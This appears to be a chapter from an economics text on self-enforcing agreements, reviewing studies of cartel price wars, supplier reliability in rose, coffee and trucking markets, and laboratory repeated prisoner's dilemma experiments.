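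Suppose the profit available to our two firms cycles through 15, 20, 19 and 10, and their discount factor is 0.57. At the peak, a firm could gain 10 by cheating but would lose future profits worth about 10.6. One period later, it could gain 9.5 and would lose only about 9.1, because the slump comes next. The firms can therefore charge the monopoly price at the peak but have to lower it just afterwards. More generally, Haltiwanger and Harrington predict that at any level of demand, prices will be lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

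In *Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, Bagwell and Staiger (1997) model demand that switches at random times between fast and slow growth. In booms, the highest prices the cartel can sustain tend to rise if fast growth now makes fast growth later more likely, and tend to fall if fast growth tends to give way to slow growth. Shorter booms and longer recessions both make the price swings larger.

The original two-firm example shows why persistence helps. At d = 0.55, the firms had to cut their boom price because a boom and a slump were equally likely to come next. If instead booms and slumps each have an 80% chance of continuing into the next period, a firm that cheats in a boom gains 10 but gives up future profits worth about 10.4, so the firms can keep the monopoly price.

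### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

Economists have tested several of these theories on the same case. From 1880 to 1886 the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads, set the rates for carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Cartels were still legal, and this one published its rates and shipments. The railroads' main competitors were ships on the Great Lakes, which charged less but could not sail when the lakes were frozen.

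In a 2022 lecture at MIT, Ellison described how the cartel monitored its members. Its manager, Albert Fink, announced an official rate and paid people to count the loaded cars leaving Chicago. He could see how much grain each railroad carried, but not whether it had secretly given a shipper a discount.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly records to test whether the railroads had switched between colluding and competing, or whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the rates. He rejected the second explanation. Over the 328 weeks, rates averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds when the railroads cooperated and 16 cents during price wars, which took up about 28% of the weeks. At the start of the first war, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week, far too sharply to be explained by a change in the cost of running trains. Green and Porter's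 theory predicts such switches, but Porter's evidence that they happened does not establish their cause.

Rotemberg and Saloner argued that strong demand caused them. They set Porter's estimates of how far the railroads departed from the agreement beside annual figures on demand:

| Year | Porter's index of departures from the agreement | Rail shipments (million bushels) | Days the lakes stayed closed after 1 April | US grain harvest (1884 = 100) |
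|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 | 91 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 | 69 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 | 90 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 | 88 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 | 100 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 | 101 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 | 95 |

The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the largest rail shipments. Low rates could have attracted that traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner also looked at lake closures and harvests, which affected demand but were outside the railroads' control. The lakes stayed closed longest in 1881 and 1885, which left shippers more dependent on rail. They were closed for equally long in 1883, when there was no price war, and in 1884, when there was one, but the 1883 harvest was 12% smaller than the 1884 harvest.

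The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on seven annual observations and a flexible use of the two measures. A poor harvest is supposed to explain why 1883 was peaceful, yet the harvest of 1881 was much worse, and a price war lasted throughout that year.

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, reanalyzed the weekly data to test the two theories against each other. He let the chance of a price war depend on whether one was already under way and on signs that a member might be cheating. By his estimates, from one week to the next, a cooperating cartel had about a 97% chance of continuing to cooperate, and a price war had about a 7% chance of ending. Those figures imply that cooperation lasted about 37 weeks at a time on average and price wars about 14. When the railroads cooperated, they charged close to the monopoly rate.

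Price wars were somewhat more likely to start after total shipments had been unexpectedly high, or after one railroad had won an unusually large share. Secret discounts attract extra traffic, so an unexplained surge gave the railroads reason to suspect cheating, much as an unexplained low price does in Green and Porter's model. The link with high shipments therefore doesn't support Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, which concerns booms that every firm can see and explain.

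Ellison concluded that the results gave some support to Green and Porter. The evidence is limited, because the period contains only 8 to 11 price wars and the effects are barely statistically significant. The estimated response was also too weak to deter cheating, since a railroad that cheated would have gained a lot of traffic while raising the risk of a price war by only a few percentage points. Fink may have been too slow to punish, or he may have relied on signs that the data do not capture. Ellison also found hints that some railroads gave secret discounts, which would not happen in Green and Porter's model.

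*Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) added corn prices from Chicago and New York. The gap between the current Chicago price and the New York price for delivery within a month reflects traders' expected cost of moving and storing the grain, so it shows how much competition the railroads faced from other routes. Mariuzzo and Walsh found that surprises in the corn market preceded the cartel's unstable periods, while predictable swings in demand did not. Unlike Ellison, they found no sign that unusual market shares mattered.

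The predictable swings did affect the railroads' prices while they were cooperating. At the same level of demand, their markups over cost were lower during a long decline than during a long rise, as Haltiwanger and Harrington predict. Surprises seem to have affected the cartel differently. The railroads could adjust their rates to prepare for the yearly thaw, but a sudden change in the corn market left them unsure what their rivals were doing. Little in the weekly data suggests that visible booms caused the price wars.

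### Cars, cement and petrol

The American car industry fits Rotemberg and Saloner's account better. In the 1955 model year, manufacturers built 7.9 million cars, compared with 5.5 million the year before and 5.8 million the year after, and quality-adjusted prices fell. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (Bresnahan 1987) compares prices across models to test whether the manufacturers stopped colluding for that year. If firms compete, a car that closely resembles a rival's model should sell for little more than it costs to make, whereas if they collude, it should matter much less who makes the similar car.

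Prices in 1954 and 1956 fit collusion, while those in 1955 fit competition. Bresnahan estimated that if the companies had also colluded in 1955, they would have sold about 7.1 million cars, roughly a quarter more than in 1954 or 1956. Demand had therefore risen considerably, and the price war raised sales further. Rotemberg and Saloner expect a price war when demand is high if firms can only collude fully or compete. However, this is a single episode, and Bresnahan's test shows how the companies behaved but not why they changed.

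Rotemberg and Saloner used cement prices to test a common belief among economists that price wars break out in recessions. They compared annual cement prices, adjusted for inflation, with the growth of the American economy from 1947 to 1981. When the economy grew one percentage point faster, cement prices grew between about 0.4 and 0.9 points more slowly. Prices rose in the recession years of 1954 and 1958 and fell in the recoveries of 1955 and 1959. This contradicts the common belief, but it is weak evidence of collusion because the comparison leaves out influences such as new cement plants and cannot show whether producers were limiting their own prices to prevent cheating.

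Rotemberg and Saloner also tested whether wages rose relative to product prices when employment was high in 20 manufacturing industries, as they would if firms cut prices in booms. This happened in seven of the ten industries where a few firms dominated and in three of the other ten. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and they acknowledge that their dividing line between the two groups was somewhat arbitrary.

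Borenstein and Shepard (1996) found that retail petrol margins in American cities were higher when sellers could expect demand to rise the next month, after controlling for current demand. Mariuzzo and Walsh regard their railroad results as confirming this finding. Both results support Haltiwanger and Harrington, because firms that expect demand to rise have more to lose from a price war today.

Petrol prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to demand. Ellison describes data that Mike Noel obtained from 14 stations along a commuter's route in Toronto. Prices jumped and then slid back in cycles of about a week, while the wholesale price showed no such pattern. Collusion may sometimes take the form of such cycles, in which case the falling prices would be part of the collusion.

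### How cartels end

Successful cartels often outlast several changes in demand. Levenstein and Suslow (2004) compared modern international cartels with earlier ones going back to the late nineteenth century and found that the modern ones lasted just under six years on average. Many cartels try to detect cheating early, for instance by selling through a joint agency or regularly reporting their sales to each other. With better information, they have less need for the price wars that Green and Porter describe.

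How long a cartel lasts is a poor guide to how much temptation to cheat it could withstand. New competitors can undercut a cartel even when all its members keep to the agreement, and prosecutors can end one that was working well. The cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, broke up in 1995 after Mark Whitacre, an executive at the member firm Archer Daniels Midland, cooperated with the FBI.

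## Do suppliers keep delivering when market prices spike?

A supplier's temptation to cheat is easier to measure than a cartel member's, because economists seldom know how much a cartel member could have gained. When a supplier ships goods at an agreed price, the spot price that day shows what she could have earned by selling them elsewhere. If she ships them to keep her customer, the relationship must be worth at least the difference to her.

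Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, applied this reasoning to Kenyan rose growers and their foreign buyers. They used Kenyan customs records, which list the seller, buyer, date and price of every export shipment, for the four years ending in August 2008. They focused on 189 relationships with at least 20 trades in the 20 weeks before January 2008. Of the 74 growers they interviewed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts specified volumes, quality or delivery dates.

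### Measuring a relationship by the temptation it survives

In the Valentine's week example, the grower's temptation was $800 and her buyer's was $2,000, for a total of $2,800, which is what the roses would sell for at the auction. The agreed price doesn't affect the total, because raising it reduces her temptation and increases his by the same amount. If both keep the agreement, the relationship must be worth at least $2,800 to them together, or 1.4 weeks of her usual revenue from him.

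Macchiavello and Morjaria made this calculation for the week each season when a buyer's roses would have fetched the most at auction. For about 40% of the relationships, that was the week of Valentine's Day. Orders are also larger at such times, with the median relationship trading about twice its average weekly volume. With twice as many roses, the minimum in the example doubles to $5,600, or 2.8 weeks' revenue. The actual minimum averaged 3.84 weeks' revenue across the 157 relationships for which they could calculate it in the season before January 2008. The separate minimums for each side averaged 2.7 weeks' revenue for the buyer and 1.6 for the grower.

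The calculation may understate a relationship's value, because the relationship could be worth much more than the largest temptation it faced, and because the calculation counts the gain from only one week of cheating. It would overstate the value if a grower could not have sold her roses at the auction price. That seems unlikely for most roses, since the Dutch auctions trade hundreds of varieties a day, but the customs records do not list which variety each grower shipped.

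### Smaller orders in expensive weeks

If a relationship is worth far more than the temptation, a slightly higher auction price should not affect how many roses the grower ships. If it is worth barely enough to outweigh the temptation, the two sides must keep the order's auction value from rising, so a 10% higher price means an order about 10% smaller. Macchiavello and Morjaria estimated that orders in the most tempting week fell by 9.4% for every 10% rise in the auction price. The price buyers paid growers did not measurably change.

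The estimate compares each relationship with itself in other seasons, after adjusting for the usual price at that time of year. It therefore depends largely on unexpected changes in the auction price premium for large roses over small ones. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 17%. Other versions of the test gave falls of 8% to 12%.

If these relationships really were at their limit, their actual value was close to the minimum, so the average relationship was worth about four weeks' revenue, little more than was needed to sustain cooperation. Growers and buyers seem to have asked less of each other when the temptation to break the agreement was greatest, as a careful cartel does in a boom.

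They could do this because they could anticipate the temptation, as with Valentine's Day. The season and the week of the year explain 70% of the variation in auction prices. In the seasons before 2008, relationships were no more likely to end in weeks when auction prices were high.

The minimum value of a relationship also rose by about half when the number of past shipments doubled. Levin's theory, in which the best contract can be the same in every period, does not predict this growth. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute it to learning. Each successful delivery makes the buyer more confident that the grower is reliable, and so willing to depend on her for more roses.

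Brugués (2026), in *Take the Goods and Run*, found a similar pattern in Ecuador's manufacturing supply chain, where the temptation falls on buyers, who receive goods on credit and can default. Trade is inefficiently low early in a relationship and approaches the efficient level over time, even though the sellers have market power. Starting small makes sense for a seller because it limits how much a new buyer can gain by defaulting.

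### Deliveries during the violence of 2008

In January 2008, after a disputed presidential election, ethnic violence broke out in parts of Kenya. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing, and none of the growers interviewed had anticipated it. To keep delivering, they had to take measures such as paying more overtime, hiring guards or setting up camps for workers in danger. A grower could avoid those costs by not delivering, so she was more tempted to let her buyers down even if she had no extra roses to sell elsewhere.

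Relative to their normal volumes, growers in the conflict regions delivered about 17% less to their direct buyers than growers elsewhere. Their auction sales fell by about half, although the auctions were paying more than most direct buyers. They gave up better-paid sales to protect their relationships. Macchiavello and Morjaria also found that growers who sold only to direct buyers kept far more of their workers than growers who sold only at auction, after controlling for differences in location and workforce.

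In the conflict regions, the share of a buyer's normal order that arrived rose with the number of past shipments, peaked at about 500 shipments, and then declined. According to the estimated curve, a buyer with 500 past shipments received about 30 percentage points more of their usual order than a buyer with 100. About a quarter of the relationships in these regions were past the peak. The rest of the country showed no such pattern.

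The proposed explanation for this curve is again that buyers learn how reliable a grower is. In a new relationship, a grower has little to lose by failing to deliver. After a few hundred shipments, she has a valuable customer who is still not quite sure of her, so delivering during a crisis greatly improves her reputation. A buyer who has received 1,000 shipments already knows that she is reliable and will blame the violence if one fails to arrive, so she loses little by not delivering. The low deliveries in the oldest relationships therefore need not mean that those relationships were weak.

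Over most of the range, growers delivered more in more valuable relationships. This is evidence against the rival explanation that buyers were insuring growers against bad luck, which predicts that growers in the most valuable relationships would have the most room to deliver less. Buyers also did not raise their prices to help growers cover the extra costs. That fits the finding that the relationships already supported as much cooperation as they could, because a grower could not have relied on a promise of extra money later.

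Most relationships survived into the following season. Of the 94 in the conflict regions, 16 did not, compared with 8 of the 95 elsewhere.

### Coffee mills and unexpected prices

After a coffee mill and a buyer agree on a price, the market price can rise far more than anyone expected. Blouin and Macchiavello (2019), in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, studied how often mills broke their promises when this happened. A coffee-washing mill buys ripe cherries from farmers during the harvest, processes them and ships the coffee abroad. Before the harvest, it signs a sale contract with a foreign buyer, and a lender advances money for the cherries against that contract. The buyer repays the lender when the coffee arrives.

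The two economists obtained the records of one such lender, covering 967 loans to 272 mills in 24 countries. The mills had signed formal contracts, but people in the trade said they were nearly impossible to enforce across borders. The main deterrent to breaking a contract was the loss of reputation and of future business with the buyer and the lender.

A little under half of the sale contracts fixed the price in advance. The rest were indexed, meaning the price followed the world market price, plus or minus an agreed amount. If the world price jumps before delivery, a mill with a fixed-price contract can gain by selling its coffee to somebody else, while a mill with an indexed contract receives the higher price anyway.

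Blouin and Macchiavello measured the price surprise for each contract by comparing the market price at delivery with what traders had expected when the contract was signed, as reflected in that day's futures price for the delivery date. When the market price was 10% higher than expected, the default rate on fixed-price contracts was about 3 percentage points higher. The average default rate on these contracts was about 13%. Defaults on indexed contracts did not measurably change.

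Much of the increase came when prices ended up 50% to 80% above what traders had expected. Klein's idea of a self-enforcing range predicts roughly this pattern.

The lender's records cover loan repayments but not coffee deliveries, so Blouin and Macchiavello counted a default when a loan was unpaid or at least 90 days late. This measure misses mills that sold their coffee elsewhere but repaid the lender on time. In 78% of cases, the original buyer repaid on time, as agreed. In another 12%, the mill or a different buyer repaid on time, which suggests that the coffee had gone to someone else. When they counted those cases as defaults too, they still found that unexpected price rises increased defaults only on fixed-price contracts.

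### Mills that could have delivered

A high world price could also force an honest mill to default, because farmers may demand more for their cherries and a mill that has already fixed its own selling price could run out of money. To rule out this explanation, Blouin and Macchiavello looked at price jumps after the harvest, when mills had already paid for nearly all of their cherries and a higher price could only make them better off.

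Defaults on fixed-price contracts were about 12 percentage points more common when delivery was due in the week after a price jump than in the week before, when defaults were almost unknown. A jump here means a rise of at least 3% in a week. The difference was 14 points when comparing the two weeks on either side of the jump, and 11 points when comparing three. Defaults on indexed contracts again did not increase.

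Price jumps clearly raise defaults, but the size of the effect is less certain because the one-week comparison includes only 70 contracts. Oddly, a 3% jump seems to raise defaults more than a 10% surprise does in the first test. Perhaps many of these jumps came when prices were already well above expectations, so a small further rise was enough to make some mills default.

Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning that the mill could have delivered but chose not to. To get the higher figure, they take the difference between the default rate when the price was higher than expected (14.5%) and when it was not (6.8%), and divide these 7.7 points by the overall default rate of 13%. But this applies the difference to every contract, including those whose price was not higher than expected. The two rates average to 13%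 only if the price was higher than expected for about four fifths of the contracts, and applying the difference to those alone gives about 48%.

The lower figure, 42%, comes from the price jumps after harvest. It is based on counting about 65% of defaults that followed weekly price rises of 1% to 3% as strategic, and on assuming that smaller and larger rises had no effect. Larger rises probably had some effect, so the true share may well be higher, and something close to half seems reasonable.

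The later history of the defaulting mills supports this reading. Nearly all of them were still in business years later, so few can have defaulted because they were failing. They were less likely to get another loan from the same lender, particularly if they had defaulted after a large price rise. The lender seems to have distinguished mills that had bad luck from mills that had taken a better offer.

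Some mills asked for a higher price instead of selling to someone else. One buyer said their company usually agreed, because it could hardly enforce the contract and did not always want to lose the supplier. Buyers did not default more often when the world price fell, although they could then have bought cheaper coffee elsewhere. They usually hedged by taking futures positions that offset price changes, and backing out of a purchase would have disrupted those positions.

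Blouin and Macchiavello estimated what the mills stood to lose by asking how valuable each relationship would have to be to explain the interest rate and type of contract the mill obtained. For the 307 loans where they could do this, the median value was 44% of the value of the sale contract, and the mean was 158% because some relationships were worth far more. The method is a useful check on the other results because it does not use actual defaults. But it assumes that a defaulting mill could keep the loan as well as sell the coffee, and mills nearly always repaid in the end, so the true values could be lower.

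### Truckers who may refuse a load

About 80% of full truckloads in the United States travel under long-term agreements between shippers and carriers. Shippers are the companies that need goods moved, and carriers are trucking companies or brokers who hire them. The contract sets a rate for each load on a route but does not require the carrier to accept any. When the spot market pays more, a carrier can refuse a load without breaching the contract, but the refusal disappoints the shipper.

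A shipper's main defence is a ranking of carriers for each route. Software offers every load to the top carrier first and moves down the list if that carrier refuses. Shippers can change the ranking at any time, and carriers who lose the top place on a route almost never get it back. Harris and Nguyen (2025), in *Long-Term Relationships in the US Truckload Freight Industry*, conclude that the threat of losing the top place makes carriers more cooperative. Their 2023 manuscript analyses 1.07 million loads that shippers offered between 2015 and 2019. The first carrier accepted 71% of them.

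The clearest evidence comes from the last weeks of a contract. Shippers periodically invite new bids for their routes, and carriers typically learn the result four or five weeks before the new contracts begin. Harris and Nguyen studied cases where a shipper put at least 30 routes out to bid at once, so that one carrier's poor performance was unlikely to have determined the timing. Once carriers knew a contract was about to end, they became 10 to 18 percentage points less likely to accept a load. This drop remains after accounting for the difference between spot and contract rates, so it reflects the lost future business more than a better price elsewhere.

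Carriers that had lost a route were 17 percentage points less likely to accept a load in the final week of the contract. They still accepted about half, presumably because many loads were worth carrying even without the prospect of future business. Carriers that had won the route again also refused more loads, but the increase was smaller. Past refusals seem to stop mattering once a new contract starts, so a carrier loses little by refusing loads in the last few weeks of the old one.

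The prospect of future loads mattered earlier in the contract too. Doubling the volume on a route made large carriers with their own trucks 6.2 percentage points more likely to accept a load. The increase was 2.0 points for brokers and 1.3 points for small carriers.

Shippers punish large carriers separately on each route. If a large carrier refuses the first load on a route, its expected time as the shipper's first choice there falls from 63.5 loads to 58.5. Its refusals on other routes make no measurable difference. Brokers are more likely to be demoted when they refuse loads on several routes at once. Harris and Nguyen found no clear punishment of small carriers. They think these relationships are better explained by shippers learning about the carriers and the carriers gradually adjusting their networks of trips.

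Losing five loads would reduce a carrier's revenue by about $5,600, but its profit by only roughly $140 to $340, given typical trucking margins of 2.5% to 6%. In January 2018, when spot rates peaked at 20% above contract rates, a carrier could have earned about $225 extra by taking an average load on the spot market. These are crude averages, but they suggest that the temptation and the punishment were similar in size. That would fit how carriers behaved that month, when they refused many more loads than usual but still accepted most.

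Indexed rates, which follow the spot market, would remove much of this temptation. *Long-Term Relationships and the Spot Market* (Harris and Nguyen, 2023) simulates a switch from fixed to indexed rates, which raises the benefits that shippers and carriers get from their relationships by 11% to 28%. But fewer carriers then turn to the spot market, and trading there becomes harder for everyone who still depends on it. In normal times, this cancels out most of the gain. Indexed rates bring an overall improvement only when demand is high and fixed rates give carriers the strongest reason to refuse loads.

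### The truck shortage of 2026

American shippers have recently faced another such period. In February 2026, spot rates were still 11 cents a mile below contract rates, according to U.S. Bank's *Spot rates rebound from late 2025 lows as contract pricing remains steady* (2026). Spot rates overtook contract rates in June. By July they averaged $3.05 a mile, compared with $2.94 under contract (Cassidy, *Shippers with little choice*, 2026).

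Carriers refused about 6% of contracted loads in October 2025, according to Ryan Transportation's *November 2025 Industry Update* (2025). Carrier Atlas' *Tender Rejections Hit 16.5%, Market Won't Balance Until Late 2027* (2026) put the figure at 16.5% for June 2026, which means carriers still accepted about five loads out of six. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but FreightWaves' *Freight Market Alert* (2026) also described widespread increases in refusals in September.

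Many relationships continued on new terms. Contract rates in July were 22% higher than a year earlier, and some carriers threatened to leave unless shippers paid more. Shippers complained to Cassidy that they had not pressed their carriers for lower prices when rates were low and had expected better treatment. But a number of carriers did keep their increases small for customers who had offered steady business and had not demanded deep rate cuts.

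It is hard to tell how common such loyalty was. Angi Acocella and colleagues (2020), cited by Harris and Nguyen, studied the same records from 2015 to 2019 and found no sign of it. When the market recovered, carriers did not accept more loads from shippers who had kept their rates high while it was weak. Research on the pandemic boom, reported in FreightWaves' *Great expectations or paper rates?*, also found that a tight market draws carriers away from long-standing customers.

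The 2026 figures also combine refusals by carriers that were unwilling to take a load with refusals by carriers that were unable to. Trucks were scarce, and equipment, insurance and labour costs were rising. In November, *Holiday Freight Meets a Tight Trucking Market* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that carriers were in a stronger position to negotiate even though there was no freight boom. A carrier with no truck available has to refuse a load whatever the spot rate is. Separating the two kinds of refusal would require a comparison like the one of coffee contracts after the harvest, when the mills already had the coffee to deliver.

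### Why the most fragile relationships are missing

Mills with indexed contracts did not default more when coffee prices rose, but that does not mean they are more trustworthy than mills with fixed-price contracts. In Blouin and Macchiavello's model, the parties consider the risk of default when they choose a type of contract. Most mills would like a fixed price because it protects them if the market falls. A buyer can safely offer one to a mill that has a lot to lose by defaulting. If the relationship is worth little, the buyer and the lender expect the mill to sell elsewhere as soon as the price rises, so the parties agree on an indexed price and the mill bears the risk of a fall.

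Records of past business support this account, because mills that had traded more with their buyer and lender were more likely to have fixed-price contracts and less likely to default on them after a price rise. The measured effect of 3 percentage points therefore comes mainly from mills with stronger relationships. If mills had received fixed-price contracts at random, a sudden price rise would probably have caused more defaults.

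The other studies have similar gaps. Only 56 of Kenya's roughly 100 established rose exporters had even one regular direct buyer, and Macchiavello and Morjaria left out pairs that traded only occasionally. Shippers tend to use the spot market on routes where they have few or unpredictable loads, so the trucking records provide little evidence about carriers with almost no future business to protect. The high survival rates in these markets apply to partners who had already judged each other reliable and had often limited their promises accordingly.

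This caution reduces output even when nobody breaks a promise. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that the average mill would produce about 16% more coffee if its contracts were perfectly enforceable. Some mills produce less because they cannot borrow enough, and others because they have no protection against falling prices. Only about a quarter of the mills in their calculation had relationships valuable enough to avoid both problems.

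## What do people do in laboratory games as payoffs and horizons change?

Growers, coffee mills and truckers choose their partners, so field studies mostly miss the pairs who never trusted each other enough to do business. Laboratory experimenters can pair strangers at random and set both the temptation and the value of the relationship. Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma and pay small sums.

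No experiment can run forever, so experimenters end games at random, a method Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978. After each round, the game continues with a probability that the players know, and this probability acts as the discount factor d. Such a game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, or four rounds if d is 3/4. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had a participant roll a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round.

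Players seem to understand the rule. When Dal Bó asked people how long a game with d = 3/4 would last, they guessed 3.8 rounds on average. The method is still an imperfect substitute for impatience. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of creating the same discount factor and found more defection where players expected longer interactions.

### Two thresholds for cooperation

Against a partner who plays the grim trigger, a player who cooperates throughout can expect R/(1 − d) points in total. If she defects, she gets T now and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when

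d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the self-enforcement constraint solved for d, where the temptation is T − R and the benefit in each later round is R − P.

The calculation assumes that she knows her partner will cooperate. A stranger might defect every time, and then a player who starts by cooperating gets S instead of P in the first round. Suppose she thinks her partner is equally likely to play the grim trigger or to always defect. If we add up what she would earn against each kind of partner and multiply by 1 − d, the grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting when

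R + (1 − d)S + dP ≥ (1 − d)T + dP + P,

which simplifies to

d ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant above this second threshold. Unlike the first, it depends on S, the payoff to a player who cooperates while her partner defects.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) set T at 50, P at 25, S at 12 and R at 32, 40 or 48. The first threshold is 0.72 when R = 32, 0.40 (10/25) when R = 40 and 0.08 when R = 48. The second is about 0.82, 0.61 (23/38) and 0.39, respectively. Raising R lowers both thresholds because it shrinks the temptation and makes future cooperation more valuable.

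Whether a player should cooperate also depends on how confident she is that her partner will. When R = 40 and d = 3/4, she expects 160 points from cooperating with a grim-trigger player and 125 from defecting, so cooperation gains her 35. Against someone who always defects, she earns 13 fewer points if she starts by cooperating. She should cooperate if she thinks the chance of a grim-trigger partner is at least 13/(13 + 35), or 27%. If d is only 1/2, cooperating with a grim-trigger player gains her just 5 points, and the chance has to be at least 72%.

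### How students learned to cooperate or defect

Dal Bó and Fréchette recruited 266 students at New York University. Each student played between 23 and 77 of these repeated games, under the same conditions throughout and with a newly drawn partner each time. The last two columns show how often students cooperated in the opening round of a game:

| Continuation probability | R | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | Cooperation, first game | Cooperation, all games |
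|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No | Never high enough | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | Yes | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | Yes | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | Yes | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | Yes | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | Yes | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first game, the continuation probability made no consistent difference to cooperation. Cooperation rates diverged as players gained experience. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, opening-round cooperation fell from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to about 6% in those that began after 110 rounds. Over the same span, it fell from 31% to 22% where d lay between the two thresholds and rose from 47% to 71% where d was above both.

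Even above both thresholds, students in three of the nine sessions cooperated less in the last game than in the first. Cooperation reached a high level in every session only when R = 48 and d = 3/4.

Luck seems to explain part of the difference between groups. Students were more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now usually facing someone else. In most conditions they were also more likely to cooperate after an unusually long game. So a group that happens to begin with a few cooperative partners can end up cooperating, while another with the same payoffs learns to defect.

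Few students seem to have used the grim trigger. Most of the students' later choices fit either constant defection or tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

### Why a valuable future is not enough

In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, 51% of participants cooperated in the opening round of their first game, compared with 34% where it could not. By the seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%. Experience therefore greatly reduced cooperation where the self-enforcement constraint failed, but on average changed it little where the constraint held.

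The pooled data also explain why early experimenters thought the future hardly mattered. Their participants played only one game under each set of conditions. With the payoffs that Roth and Murnighan used, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation by an estimated 13 percentage points in people's first game and 61 points in their fifteenth.

The possible loss from being betrayed explains much of the remaining variation. In two of the experiments, games continued with probability 7/8, which was above both thresholds. In the first, a player whose partner betrayed her lost a third of what a round of mutual cooperation was worth, and by the seventh game 86% of participants started by cooperating. In the second, she lost three and a half times what such a round was worth, and only about a third of participants cooperated. The temptation was also somewhat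 larger in the second experiment, but the main difference was in how much trust cooperation required. By the calculation above, to justify cooperating, a player needed to believe there was at least a 5% chance of a cooperative partner in the first experiment and 35% in the second.

An agreement can therefore satisfy the self-enforcement constraint and still never begin, because each side fears being the only one to keep it. That fear matters less to the rose growers and their regular buyers, who have already traded hundreds of shipments, than to two students who have just met.

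Dal Bó's earlier experiment, with 390 students in Los Angeles, comes close to isolating the first threshold. He used two payoff tables. The second threshold is about 0.67 in both, but the first is 0.54 in one and 0.45 in the other. With d = 1/2, mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only under the second table. After each student's first three games, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first table and 19% under the second. The small change in payoffs had the predicted effect, although 19% is still far below what the pairs could have achieved. When d rose to 3/4, above both thresholds in both tables, both players still cooperated in only 21% of rounds under the first table and 26% under the second.

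Doubts about the partner do not explain every departure from the theory. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told people they were playing against a robot that used the grim trigger. People cooperated more in the first round when the game was more likely to continue, but overall they cooperated more than the theory predicts. Some defected after cooperating, and others tried to cooperate after defecting, which was pointless because the robot defected in every round after a player's first defection.

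In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do and found that the answers were generally accurate. In a 2024 review, Rossetti and Hilbe conclude that theory accurately describes when people cooperate but has difficulty predicting which strategies they will use in games with no fixed end.

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should leave a player's decision unchanged. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the scale of the payoffs had no statistically significant effect in their pooled data, but the amounts of money varied over a narrow range. In their own experiment, the largest temptation, 18 points, was worth about 11 cents.

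### Hidden breaches and changing partners

Some experimenters have made cheating hard to identify, as it is in Green and Porter's theory of cartels. In one experiment described in the pooled survey, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had a computer reverse each player's choice one time in eight. Both players saw only the altered choices, so neither could tell whether the other had meant to defect.

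People cooperated at least about as often as the pooled data would predict without such errors. They did this by being more patient than the grim trigger allows. Many waited for two or three apparent defections before retaliating, or resumed cooperating after a period of punishment. In a different design by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette, where players received a noisy signal of each other's choices, cooperation fell as the noise increased. The effect of uncertainty may therefore depend on what the players can see.

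Matthew Embrey, Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti ran another experiment to test the theory that players who can renegotiate harsh punishments have to settle for less cooperation. They offered players a middle level of effort, the most they could sustain according to the theory, but players rarely chose it. However, forgiving strategies became more common among those who cooperated when the theory called for short punishments.

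Cooperation is much harder to maintain when partners keep changing. John Duffy and Jack Ochs placed people in groups of 6 or 14 and gave them a new, anonymous partner every round. Cooperation fell to about the level seen in one-shot games, while people with fixed partners cooperated slightly more as they gained experience. In theory, the groups with changing partners could have kept cooperating, because anyone who meets a defector can start defecting too, until defection spreads back to the person who began it. Telling players how much their current partner had earned in the previous match increased cooperation. A reputation with outsiders seems to deter cheating only if outsiders can learn something about a person's past.

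### Games with a known last round

When both players know how many rounds there will be, backward reasoning implies that both will defect from the start. Dal Bó compared games of exactly four rounds with games that lasted four rounds on average. In the first round, 35% of players cooperated when the length was fixed and 46% when it was random. By the fourth round, the figures were 11% and 35%. The 11% is close to the rate in his one-shot games, so most people stopped cooperating once no later rounds remained.

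Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments whose results seemed contradictory, because people defected earlier with experience in some and later in others. The economists also ran their own experiment, in which each student played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Half of the students had "easy" payoffs and the rest had "difficult" ones, with a larger temptation to defect and a larger loss from being betrayed.

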